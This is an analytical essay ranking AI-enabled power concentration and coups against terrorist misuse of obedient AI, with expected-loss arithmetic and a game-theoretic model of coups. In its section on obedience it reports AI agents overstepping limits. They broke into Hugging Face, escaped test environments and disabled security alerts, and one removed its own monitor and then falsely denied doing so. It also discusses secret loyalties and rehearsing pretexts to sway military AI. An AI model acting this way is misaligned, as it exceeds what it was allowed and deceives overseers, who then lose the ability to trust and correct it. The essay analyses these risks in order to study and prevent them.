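# Power concentration or misuse: which is the greater risk if AI obeys its controllers?

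## The question and the terms it uses

Advanced AI could do great harm in two broad ways. It might pursue goals that nobody gave it, which is the main worry of AI alignment research, or it might work as intended for people with bad intentions. Researchers who study the second kind of harm disagree about what to fear most. Some worry most that a small group will use AI to seize or entrench political power, and others that terrorists will use it to kill on a very large scale. The ranking matters because governments, companies and charities have limited money and attention, and because some protections against one danger may make the other worse.

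In one hypothetical case, a country in a standoff with a rival rushes to replace its soldiers with AI-controlled robots. Engineers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of government, but nobody has decided which should prevail when the two conflict. When the head of government orders the robots to close the legislature, they obey. This case adapts a scenario in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a few people might use AI to take over a state. In a second case, a terrorist cell with no trained biologist runs a capable AI model on its own computer. The members ask how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, grow it and release it, and the model advises them as a patient specialist would. In both cases, the AI follows instructions and has no aims of its own.

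*Obedient AI* is AI that reliably does what its controllers intend, whatever their aims. Its *controllers* are the people whose instructions it follows in practice, such as company leaders, officials or commanders, whether or not they legally own it. Any claim about obedient AI has to specify whom the system obeys, as the terrorist case shows. A company that sells access to a chatbot normally wants it to refuse questions about weapons, so a chatbot that obeyed the company perfectly would give the cell no help with them. The cell would have to become the controller some other way. It might download an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and train the refusals away. It might also steal a model, or find a prompt that gets round a company's safeguards, in which case the system obeys the user instead of the company.

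Obedience is also narrower than what many researchers mean by alignment. Forethought distinguishes AI aligned to one or a few people from AI aligned to something broader, such as the good of society. Robots aligned in the broader sense might refuse an order to close the legislature.

*Mass-casualty misuse* is the use of AI by terrorists or other non-state actors to kill large numbers of people, mainly with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Much of the evidence about it concerns *uplift*, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with the tools they had before.

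The word "misuse" causes confusion because some authors also apply it to power grabs. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Supposing that the geniuses follow instructions, he separates "misuse for destruction", for example by terrorists, from "misuse for seizing power", by a dictator or a rogue company. Forethought likewise writes of coup-related misuse. A claim that misuse is the greatest danger from AI may therefore support either answer to this report's question. From here on, "misuse" without further qualification means only mass-casualty misuse.

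The two dangers differ in who acts and why, though some cases are borderline. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state launches a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. Such an attack could kill many people, but it still counts as power concentration because the attacker holds state office and wants more power.

### Power, concentration and coups

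In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Power in this sense is already unequal. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

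*Power concentration* means that a small group gains large, unchecked power over everyone else. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the guide, describes the risk in nearly those words in *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*. The concentration is *extreme* when the group makes all the important decisions. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution does this today, not even the most powerful government, and that a group that had captured one government might still be far from doing so.

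Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They include permanence in the definition, while 80,000 Hours treats it as a likely result of extreme concentration. A definition that includes permanence describes a rarer and worse event, so two people can agree on every fact and still give very different probabilities for "extreme power concentration". Concentration and permanence are easier to argue about separately, so whether a given concentration of power leads to *lock-in*, a state of affairs such as a regime that becomes nearly impossible to reverse, remains a further question.

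An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and it identifies three sources of danger. *Singular loyalty* means that AI is openly built to follow one person or small group rather than the law or an institution. *Secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to serve one actor while appearing to serve others. *Exclusive access* means that a few people use the strongest capabilities while rivals and overseers have weaker ones.

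A head of state may not need force to seize more power, because he can work within the political system to remove checks on it. Political scientists call this backsliding. At its extreme, when he has removed the checks that could have stopped him, it is an *executive coup*, or self-coup. If he relied on advanced AI to do this, it is also an AI-enabled coup.

Power can also concentrate without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes how some actors might grow rich enough to influence or bypass existing institutions, and how most people might lose the ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. An *intelligence explosion*, very fast AI progress caused by AI systems that improve AI systems, could speed this up by giving one developer a lead that its competitors cannot close. Evidence that coups are rare in mature democracies is therefore relevant to only part of the risk.

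### What it means for one danger to outrank the other

Someone who calls power concentration a greater risk than misuse may mean that it is more likely, that it would be worse if it happened, or that it is more worth working on next. These claims require different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let C stand for power concentration and M for mass-casualty misuse, both over the same period, and let O stand for the condition that AI is obedient. P(C | O) is then the probability of power concentration given obedient AI, and L(C) is the loss if it happens. "Likelier" means

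P(C | O) > P(M | O)

and "worse if it happens" means

L(C) > L(M).

Neither inequality settles which danger is greater overall. The usual way to combine them is to compare expected losses, that is, probability times loss:

P(C | O) × L(C) > P(M | O) × L(M).

Dividing through gives a form that shows what each side has to prove:

L(C) / L(M) > P(M | O) / P(C | O).

Someone who thinks a terrorist attack is, say, twice as likely as power concentration can still rank power concentration as the greater risk if they think it would be more than twice as bad. The same reasoning applies with the two risks swapped.

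Both inputs are hard to pin down. For probabilities a natural starting point is a *base rate*, how often an event has happened in a comparable set of past cases, but no past ruler or terrorist had the AI that this debate is about, and people can reasonably differ over which cases compare. Losses have no common unit. An attack takes lives, whereas a dictatorship may take lives and also takes away people's say in how they live, and some exchange rate between the two has to enter the sum. Each danger also comes in many sizes. An attack might kill a few thousand people or a large part of humanity, and a coup might capture one small country for a decade or the whole world for good. A more careful calculation adds up the possible outcomes i of each danger:

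expected loss = Σ P(i | O) × L(i).

Which danger ranks as greater can therefore depend on how severe a disaster must be to count. One might cause a larger number of moderate disasters while the other causes more of the very worst.

The claim about what to work on next concerns the effect of additional effort, and the size of a problem is only one part of that. 80,000 Hours assesses problems under the headings of scale, neglectedness and solvability (solvability also goes by the name of tractability). Let G be the good done, S the share of the problem that people have solved, and R the money or labour already at work on it. A common way to write the test is

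ΔG/ΔR = (ΔG/ΔS) × (ΔS ÷ (ΔR/R)) × (1/R).

The left-hand side is the good that one more unit of resources does. On the right, ΔG/ΔS is scale, the amount of good done by solving a given share of the problem. The middle factor is tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. The last factor, 1/R, is neglectedness. The product of the three factors simplifies to the left-hand side, so the formula is an identity, and we can learn nothing about the world from it until someone supplies values for the factors.

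Expected loss enters this expression through scale, which the other two factors can outweigh. If many people already work on misuse and few on power concentration, a person can consistently believe that misuse is the greater danger and that the next researcher should work on power concentration. But a small R does not guarantee a high return, since few people may work on a problem because nothing they could do would help. 80,000 Hours concedes a version of this difficulty when it says that prevention is so neglected that it is hard to tell how tractable it is.

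A safeguard may change both probabilities at once, which the formula leaves out because it treats each problem separately. The safeguard's benefit is the expected loss it removes from one danger minus any it adds to the other. For example, restricting the strongest AI to a few trusted people could keep it from terrorists but also leave nobody able to check those few.

### Obedience is an assumption

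The comparison assumes O, but in 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI could not get their own systems to satisfy it. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In a technical report in August, the company called the agents' actions "unintended" and said they were a by-product of attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. The agents were working on the task OpenAI had given them, but they used means it had not authorised.

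The problem extended beyond one laboratory and one summer. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported on a British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after agents again escaped a closed test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

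Two smaller incidents from October, reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), are in some ways more instructive. On 3 October, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat application. While fixing a testing system, it treated this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI does not know whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. According to Hindustan Times, the company disclosed on 18 November that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

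Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that calling such events "rogue" is unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is a fair caution about motives, and the agent that silenced the alerts may only have misread an instruction. But it makes little difference to the definition of obedience. Obedient AI does what its controllers intend, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended to cut off its security team.

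It is much less clear how often such failures occur. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures gave the root cause in full. The list shows that the failures recur, but it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because it leaves out the occasions when agents acted as they should.

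Obedience comes in degrees, and partial obedience may not affect the two dangers equally. A terrorist cell needs good advice for a while, whereas a ruler who has dismissed his soldiers and officials depends on his AI for as long as he means to rule. On this reasoning, unreliable AI would hinder would-be rulers more than would-be mass killers, though this is an inference from the definitions and not an empirical finding. If obedience were instead all or nothing, the probability of O would not change which risk is greater, because it would multiply both expected losses. A low probability would only make the whole question less important relative to the danger from AI with aims of its own.

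But misalignment would deter people from attempting a coup only if they noticed it. Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, but sees a risk that they would attempt one with AI that only appeared loyal. Such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power for themselves.

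## Who puts power concentration first, and what exactly they claim

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who co-wrote its report on AI-enabled coups, ranks coups above terrorists' use of AI for biological attacks and above the use of AI for cyberattacks. About half an hour into AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host, Daniel Filan, asks how high coups belong on the list of frightening things that advanced AI could do. Davidson puts them "maybe second" in importance, behind AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. He thinks extra effort on coups matters more than extra effort against AI takeover, because so few people work on coups.

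Filan then asks Davidson whether he thinks coups are worse than terrorism or more likely. Davidson warns that he has not thought about the comparison in depth, and gives reasons for both. So the most explicit statement of the ranking is provisional, and it comes from someone who specialises in one of the two dangers.

Others who worry about power concentration tend to make weaker or different claims. Forethought's report urges everyone committed to democracy and freedom to make preventing such coups a top priority, but it leaves room for other top priorities. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by where another person could do the most good. Much of the case for ranking power concentration above terrorism therefore has to be put together from claims people made for other purposes.

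These people are connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' guide, also wrote the Forethought report with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the organisations whose advice shapes its list of problems.

### Likelihood

Davidson thinks coups are more likely because very many people want more power, while few want to see everyone dead. He says many of those who want power will control a lot of AI by default, because a handful of companies are developing it. The few who want everyone dead would have to get hold of systems that developers are already testing for their usefulness in biological attacks. He adds that everyone with power has an interest in building defences against an engineered plague, and that AI can help to build them.

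He does not claim that the question of misuse by terrorists is settled. He thinks stopping the release of open-weight models may or may not become necessary past a certain level of capability, depending on how far ahead closed models stay, how fast defences arrive, and how hard the other ingredients of an attack are to obtain.

Davidson compares everyone who is ambitious with the tiny group who want human extinction. But far fewer people would overthrow a constitution to gain power than would like to have more of it. A fairer comparison would be between people prepared to stage a coup and people prepared to kill, say, a million strangers, and the gap between those groups may be a good deal smaller. Forethought's report is more careful here than Davidson is in conversation, since Forethought declines in a footnote to say how common it is for people to want to seize power.

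Davidson does offer a number for one kind of coup. AXRP has him putting the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, about the same as his figure for AI takeover, though he calls it "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, and quite likely that their leaders will want to increase their own power at least a little. He is less sure that anyone will take an egregious step, such as building a secret loyalty into a system, or that the plan will then work. He supposes that two steps have a 40 percent chance each, which gives

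0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

close enough to 10 percent for an estimate this rough. While explaining it he wonders whether the figure ought to be higher, because a company and a head of state offer separate routes to a coup and one could add their probabilities together.

Davidson's 10 percent is for a coup in one country, with no end date. It is not P(C | O), the probability of power concentration given obedient AI, partly because such a coup need not amount to extreme power concentration. Part of his doubt is about whether plotters could be confident that their AI was not secretly misaligned. Assuming obedience removes that worry, so his figure should presumably be higher under that assumption. The larger gap is that he gives no probability for a terrorist attack, which is the other side of the inequality.

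80,000 Hours is vaguer still about the outcome. In its guide, updated in October 2025, it calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", such as AI replacing human workers and feedback loops that give one developer a big lead. It says only that the probability of extreme concentration itself is high enough to be very concerning, and it lists several ways power might stay distributed. For instance, capabilities such as persuasion might have a low ceiling, or regulators' ordinary response might be enough.

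Hadshar expects the danger of extreme power concentration to come from future AI systems that can do most or all human work. In a podcast that 80,000 Hours released in March 2026, she said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration, only about the moderate kind.

Hadshar also disagrees with Davidson about how power would become concentrated. Both take seriously military takeovers, wealth and the erosion of people's ability to understand events, but she gives more weight than he does to the last two. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems supplied by technology companies help choose the candidates, voters pick whoever promises the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. The objection that coups are far-fetched therefore weakens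 Davidson's argument more than hers.

### Severity and permanence

Davidson compares the harms by asking which danger is more likely to have permanent effects. He can easily imagine a ruler using AI to seize control and keep it for a very long time. A terrorist could in principle cause human extinction, but Davidson thinks this is hard to do with a biological weapon, particularly if people are using AI to develop defences at the same time.

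This sets a very high bar for terrorism. An attack that killed 50 million people would fall far short of extinction, though most people would count it among the worst events in history. Davidson's argument is strong if only permanent outcomes matter. But he has said little about disasters on that smaller scale, so if they also count, the ranking is open again. His view of which coups matter most depends on values too. On what he calls a hard-nosed longtermist view, where the concern is who controls the resources of space in the distant future, a coup in a weak country matters much less than one in the United States. On a humanitarian view, it is still awful for the people who live there.

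Hadshar is less confident about permanence. She told 80,000 Hours that she is sceptical of claims that anything will last for ever, because people tend to lack imagination about how things might change. She does think an AI-equipped regime could outlast earlier dictatorships, because rival states helped to bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and a single world power would have no rivals. But she thinks extreme concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years or a hundred. Her position is easier to defend than one that depends on permanence, but it weakens the main reason for ranking a dictatorship above a mass killing, since a society can recover from a ten-year dictatorship.

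In its guide, 80,000 Hours gives "a fair bit of weight" to the common-sense view that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. It calls its more specific arguments about tyranny and lost opportunities more brittle.

### Where another person should work

80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems looks like the clearest institutional endorsement of the ranking. The organisation added AI-enabled power grabs near the top in June 2025. It had previously covered similar issues under "risks of stable totalitarianism", which it treated as an emerging challenge. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says the problem is so neglected that working on it might be even more important than working on AI takeover. It also says 80,000 Hours is unsure how likely or severe power grabs could be, that the problem may prove less pressing as more people look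 into it, and that it might not be a big additional problem if people dealt adequately with the others on the list.

By March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed misaligned AI, the use of AI to seize and hold power, and catastrophic pandemics, in that order. Its emerging problems included malicious actors using AI to create catastrophically dangerous new weapons. At the end of July 2026, the menu on its website still had extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics under "core problems", with "catastrophic AI misuse" a tier lower, under "emerging priorities".

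The problem categories 80,000 Hours uses overlap, so its ranking doesn't show that it considers AI-assisted terrorism a minor danger. The biological part of that danger falls largely under pandemics, which 80,000 Hours ranks third, just below power concentration. In its description of that problem, 80,000 Hours says AI may lower the barriers to creating devastating biological weapons. The pandemics category also covers more than terrorism, so its rank doesn't show how 80,000 Hours rates terrorism alone.

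With its list, 80,000 Hours tries to identify the problems that are furthest from getting the attention they need, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. It gives power grabs as an example because the field is so new. It adds that the exact order is almost certainly wrong in some respects, and that the list reflects the great weight it gives to future generations and to events that could entrench a power structure. If it cared only about people alive today, but still expected transformative AI by 2030, it thinks AI risks and biological risks would plausibly remain its top issues, though it does not say which would come first.

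Hadshar shows how much of the case for working on power concentration can come from neglectedness. She told 80,000 Hours that extreme concentration could be one hundredth as important as preventing extinction and still be competitive as a place to put more effort. In the formula for the good that one more unit of resources does, this holds if the two problems are equally tractable and about a hundred times as many resources already go to preventing extinction. The hundredfold difference in scale then cancels against the hundredfold difference in R:

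(1/100) × (1/(R/100)) = 1/R.

Her comparison is with extinction, though, so the calculation would need different values for terrorism.

Although 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration high on its list, its guide advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. Publicity might prompt ambitious people to try to seize power, or start a scramble among factions that each fear another will seize it first. But for someone well placed to help, the guide says working on the problem is "pretty likely" to be the best option.

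### When one danger leads to the other

Boaz Barak is a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI and says he speaks for neither. His *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reviews several overlapping ways the arrival of highly capable AI could go wrong, including catastrophic misuse, misalignment and the concentration of power among a few people. He is "particularly concerned" about concentration, and does not think a future under a small group of unelected humans would be good even if everyone were materially well off. But he guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", a combination of failures with no single cause.

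In the example he sketches, people lose their jobs and blame AI, and public opinion turns against it. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic harm. The American government panics and bars new models from general release, so only the laboratories and the national security agencies have the strongest AI. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary military advantage and is tempted to strike first.

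Terrorism and power concentration are both links in this chain, and neither would have to be catastrophic by itself. This makes expected losses harder to compare, because P(C | O) and P(M | O) are no longer separate quantities. A modest terrorist attack makes concentration more likely, so some of the harm from concentration would not have happened without misuse, and preventing the attack would help prevent the war. Barak's story is only an illustration, and a complicated chain of events is less probable than any one of its links. But it shows that the expected benefit of preventing a small attack can be much larger than the number of lives the attack would have taken.

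### The argument in full

The case for ranking power concentration above mass-casualty misuse can be reconstructed as follows. Davidson comes closest to holding all of it.

1. Many more people want great power than want to kill on a vast scale, and enough of them would break the rules to get it.
2. Some of these people will already control the strongest AI. Terrorists will have to get past its safeguards, or wait until a model of similar strength is free to download.
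3. Obedient AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. It does less for terrorists, who must still obtain materials, make a weapon and deliver it.
4. Companies and governments have good reason to defend everyone against mass killing. They are less reliable defenders against power concentration, because some of their own leaders stand to gain from it.
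5. Power concentration is therefore at least about as likely as a catastrophic attack.
6. A small group with obedient AI would probably rule badly and could rule for a very long time, whereas a society could recover from almost any attack.
7. Power concentration therefore has the greater expected loss.
8. Far fewer people work on it, and additional work could reduce it.
9. That work would not increase the danger of misuse by enough to cancel the benefit.
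10. The next unit of effort should therefore go to power concentration.

Some of these same authors give grounds for disputing several of the premises. On the third, Barak agrees that attackers face physical obstacles as well as a lack of knowledge, but he thinks biological weapons may be the case where knowledge matters most, since many people could get the materials and equipment. On the ninth, 80,000 Hours accepts that the risk from biological weapons would be much lower if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, which implies that spreading access could raise that risk. It replies that many safeguards help with several dangers at once, but does not claim that the trade-offs disappear.

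Refuting one premise does not necessarily refute the conclusion. A critic who disputes the fifth step, about likelihood, also has to answer the sixth, about severity and permanence. Someone who rejects both could still reach the tenth step through the eighth and ninth.

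## How obedient AI removes the need for human cooperation

A ruler cannot patrol a capital, collect taxes or run a power station alone. He needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. Much of the case for ranking power concentration above terrorism depends on the idea that obedient AI would free rulers from this need. Judging that idea requires knowing how the need for cooperation limits rulers now and which part of that limit AI would remove.

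### What people can withhold

People can resist a power grab at different stages. An official can stop it beforehand by leaking the plot, a soldier can stop it while it is under way by refusing an order, and workers can make the country ungovernable afterwards by striking. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior American justice officials left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. It adds that soldiers often refuse orders to assist in coups, and that even autocrats need the support of groups such as the army.

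As an example of resistance after a coup, Davidson told AXRP about Ghana, where discontent with a military regime spread so widely that the regime handed the country back to a more democratic government. The soldiers were part of the society they ruled, and the country could not function well without other people's cooperation. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced those people.

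Human cooperation has never been a reliable safeguard. Dictators have usually found enough people to staff their prisons, and a coup may need very few. Forethought lists coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and 10 carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Groups this small can win only if the rest of the army lets them, and AI would change the army's reasons for doing so.

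### A coup as a coordination game

Davidson takes his account of those reasons from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Few soldiers want to fight others in their own army, so in a struggle for power each unit tries to end up on the winning side. It chooses a side based less on whom it likes than on whom it expects to win, and that expectation depends on what it thinks the other units will do.

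Suppose an army has 100 units of equal strength. A plotter commands 10 of them, and each of the other 90 must choose between him and the government. Let p be a unit's estimate of the probability that the coup succeeds, and L what it loses by ending up on the losing side. Singh's argument is about p. To allow for refusal on principle, let c be what it costs a unit to join any coup at all, through guilt or a broken oath. Backing the government costs the unit pL on average, and joining the plotter costs it c + (1 − p)L. It joins if

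c + (1 − p)L < pL,

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + c/(2L).

A unit with no scruples (c = 0) joins if it thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. If c is 0.4L, a unit joins only when p is above 0.7. If c is at least L, it never joins.

If all 90 units have the same scruples, c = 0.4L, there are two stable outcomes. If they all expect the government to survive, p is near zero, so nobody joins the coup and it fails. If they all expect the coup to succeed, p is near one, so everybody joins and it succeeds. The units' opinion of the government is the same in both cases.

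The plotter has to raise p above 0.7. He can seize the radio station and announce that the senior generals support him, exaggerating only as much as people will believe. He can also occupy important buildings, or call the generals together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson says a minority can win even when most of the army prefers the government, because units that dislike the coup cannot safely find out how many others feel the same.

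A refusal therefore deprives the plotter of a unit and, if other units see it, lowers their estimate of his chances. One commander who goes on air to say that his troops are loyal may be enough to bring p back under 0.7. In established democracies the plotter starts from a hopeless position, because soldiers there are strongly committed to the constitution (c is high) and expect their colleagues to be too (p is low).

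He also has to recruit his first ten units without anyone giving him away. If each of the ten commanders he approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him, the plot stays secret with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

He has about one chance in three of even reaching the day of the coup.

### The same coup without soldiers

Davidson imagines an army controlled by AI, in which 10 percent of the systems are loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent do nothing during a chaotic constitutional crisis. The plotter would then face no opposition from the rest of the army. Davidson has secret loyalty in mind, but the result is the same if the loyalty is open.

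The plotter has no commanders to approach, so nobody can report him and the 0.35 becomes 1. The estimate p no longer matters either, because the 90 passive units do not choose a side by guessing who will win. They would stay where they were even if the whole country knew that he had only ten units, knowledge that would have defeated him in the human version.

So the plotter no longer needs persuasion, either to recruit quietly beforehand or to bluff on the day. He still has to get software that obeys him into ten units and a rule to stay passive into the other ninety, and his ten must be strong enough to hold the capital against police and crowds. But the contest is now over what software the army will use, which is decided earlier and by far fewer people than serve in an army. Davidson thinks the people best placed to interfere would be those who handle procurement and set up the software.

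The example depends heavily on 90 units staying passive. If just 11 of them would defend the legislature by force, the plotter is outnumbered. Setting military robots to do nothing in a political crisis lets whoever has a few loyal units win here, even though it sounds cautious. The example also assumes full automation. With 10 loyal robot units, 40 passive ones and 50 human ones, the plotter must again worry about what the human units expect, although he starts with a core that will not desert him.

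Davidson acknowledges that it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. He expects an automated military to consist of hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, and he thinks it might be very hard to make them all obey one small group. He raises this as an obstacle to a company plotting in secret, but it is probably a smaller obstacle for a head of state, who can openly demand obedience from every supplier.

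### From the army to the economy

A democracy could build an army loyal to one person without anyone intending a coup. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. According to Forethought, today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Robots that obey the commander-in-chief would therefore look like a continuation of current practice. Davidson thinks such an army would go against the spirit of the American Constitution, but he isn't confident that a court reading the text literally would find it illegal, and the text makes no provision for robots.

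Forethought also thinks militaries are less likely to deploy AI trained to take part in coups than AI whose training never covered coups. AI with this gap in its training might or might not obey an order to arrest the legislature. This uncertainty offers some protection, because a would-be dictator cannot be sure how his robots will behave until he gives the order. The protection is weaker if he has advanced AI to help him predict their behavior.

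Civil servants resist less dramatically, by interpreting orders narrowly, delaying, leaking, or resigning. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president has AI deployed throughout the executive branch, with instructions to put his directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, the press objects, and the courts let him proceed. When only people can do the work, mass resignations can halt a ministry. In this scenario AI can do the work, so the resignations only remove officials the president would otherwise have to dismiss. Davidson notes that opponents could not easily replace the president's AI with their own, because theirs would have no legal authority to act.

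Workers are the hardest to replace. They can strike, and they pay the taxes that fund the state. Forethought compares AI with oil. Governments funded by natural resources tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies might become less accountable too. But a ruler could withstand a long general strike only if machines did physical work on a huge scale. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that building robots that can match people at every task will require significant technical progress.

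Dictators normally share money and offices with generals, party officials and business owners because they cannot rule without them. Forethought argues that a leader who came to power with human help could later replace everyone with loyal AI, including his closest allies, and then do whatever he wanted. A general who foresaw this would have good reason not to help, which is a problem for the plotter as long as the early steps still need people. But the general may help anyway because he trusts the plotter or fears that a worse rival will seize power first.

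The requirements differ a great deal from step to step:

| Step | What AI must be able to do | Where it must be in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seize the capital | Operate weapons without soldiers and hold buildings against police and crowds | In enough units to act, while the other units stay passive |
| Govern without willing officials | Carry out civil servants' work and apply orders to individual cases | Across the main ministries, with legal authority to act |
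| Survive a general strike | Run and repair power, transport, farms and factories | Throughout essential industries, with very many robots |
| Discard supporters | Supervise and maintain all the other systems | In every post whose holder could bring the ruler down |

The first step needs the least deployment, but even that is well beyond present practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies and have built AI that assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of actions for attacking a target. These tools support soldiers and commanders, who can still refuse to cooperate. The argument that obedient AI removes the need for human cooperation is therefore a forecast, and it gets weaker if armies keep people in charge of most weapons or if robots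 improve slowly.

### Can AI refuse as people do?

If human refusal protects us, the obvious response is to train AI to refuse too. Forethought itself recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and not to help others break it. Robots trained this way would refuse to take part in a military coup or close a legislature, whoever gave the order.

Refusal works differently, however, when one AI model controls many units. Suppose the plotter needs ten units out of 100, and each human commander independently has a 5 percent chance of going along with him. The chance that at least ten do so is about 3 percent. Now suppose that a single model controls all 100 units, and that a given legal pretext has a 5 percent chance of convincing it. The plotter has a 5 percent chance of getting the entire army. He can also rehearse. Forethought suggests that someone with a lot of computing power could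 search for arguments that win military AI over. If he can try twenty different pretexts on a private copy of the model, each with an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A human commander might report the first attempt, but the private copy has nobody to tell.

The same uniformity can help the defenders. If a plotter needed ten of 100 human commanders and each had a 20 percent chance of joining, he would almost certainly get enough, whereas if a model that reliably refused held all 100 posts, he would get none. This protection depends on how reliable the refusals are. In 2025 Forethought judged AI nowhere near robust enough. It warned that a single bad response from a military system might be catastrophic, and that armies should not deploy AI until it is far more robust.

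The law is also an imperfect guide to which orders AI should refuse. Some dangerous acts may be legal. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any lawful instruction, which could include building secret loyalties into the next generation of systems. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal. If developers respond by training AI to follow the letter of the law, a plotter can look for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

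Filan raised the opposite worry with Davidson, that a state whose machines always enforced the law might be too stable. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and it may be good that parts of a country can sometimes break away. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. But he pointed out that an automated army cannot avoid the issue. If California tried to secede, whatever the AI did would follow from choices people had made years earlier. He suggested that AI might act on a prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

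Anthropic asks its Claude models to do more than obey the law. The constitution it published for them, which describes how the company wants them to behave, asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still check the power, and whether the action depends on concealment. These tests could catch a power grab that was technically legal, but they require more judgement from the model than applying a statute would.

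In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak calls the constitution's section thoughtful and shares its aim, but thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent power concentration is "doomed to fail". One of his reasons is that AI has no mandate. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for American civil liberties, but he would not want an AI to leak classified information, and he considers it deeply undemocratic for companies to design an AI to do so.

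This objection is strongest against AI that acts on its own initiative. A robot that only refuses to fire takes much less power for itself than one that leaks secrets or arrests a president. But in Davidson's example the 90 passive units have in effect already refused, and the plotter still wins. Refusal protects the legislature only if the ten loyal units also refuse. Otherwise some machines would have to fight for the government, and people would have to trust them to recognise which side that was. Simulations by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz cite, give some reason for caution about such trust, because the language models in them disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

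Barak's second reason is that AI usually lacks the context to recognise a power grab. A human official goes home, talks to neighbours and reads the news, while an AI model in a classified facility may see only what its users show it. Forethought likewise expects AI to be easier to fool, since its controllers could give it false information or train it on false claims. Some orders, such as one to surround the legislature, look suspicious without any context, but a request for a list of people behind on their taxes looks routine unless one knows that they all belong to the opposition.

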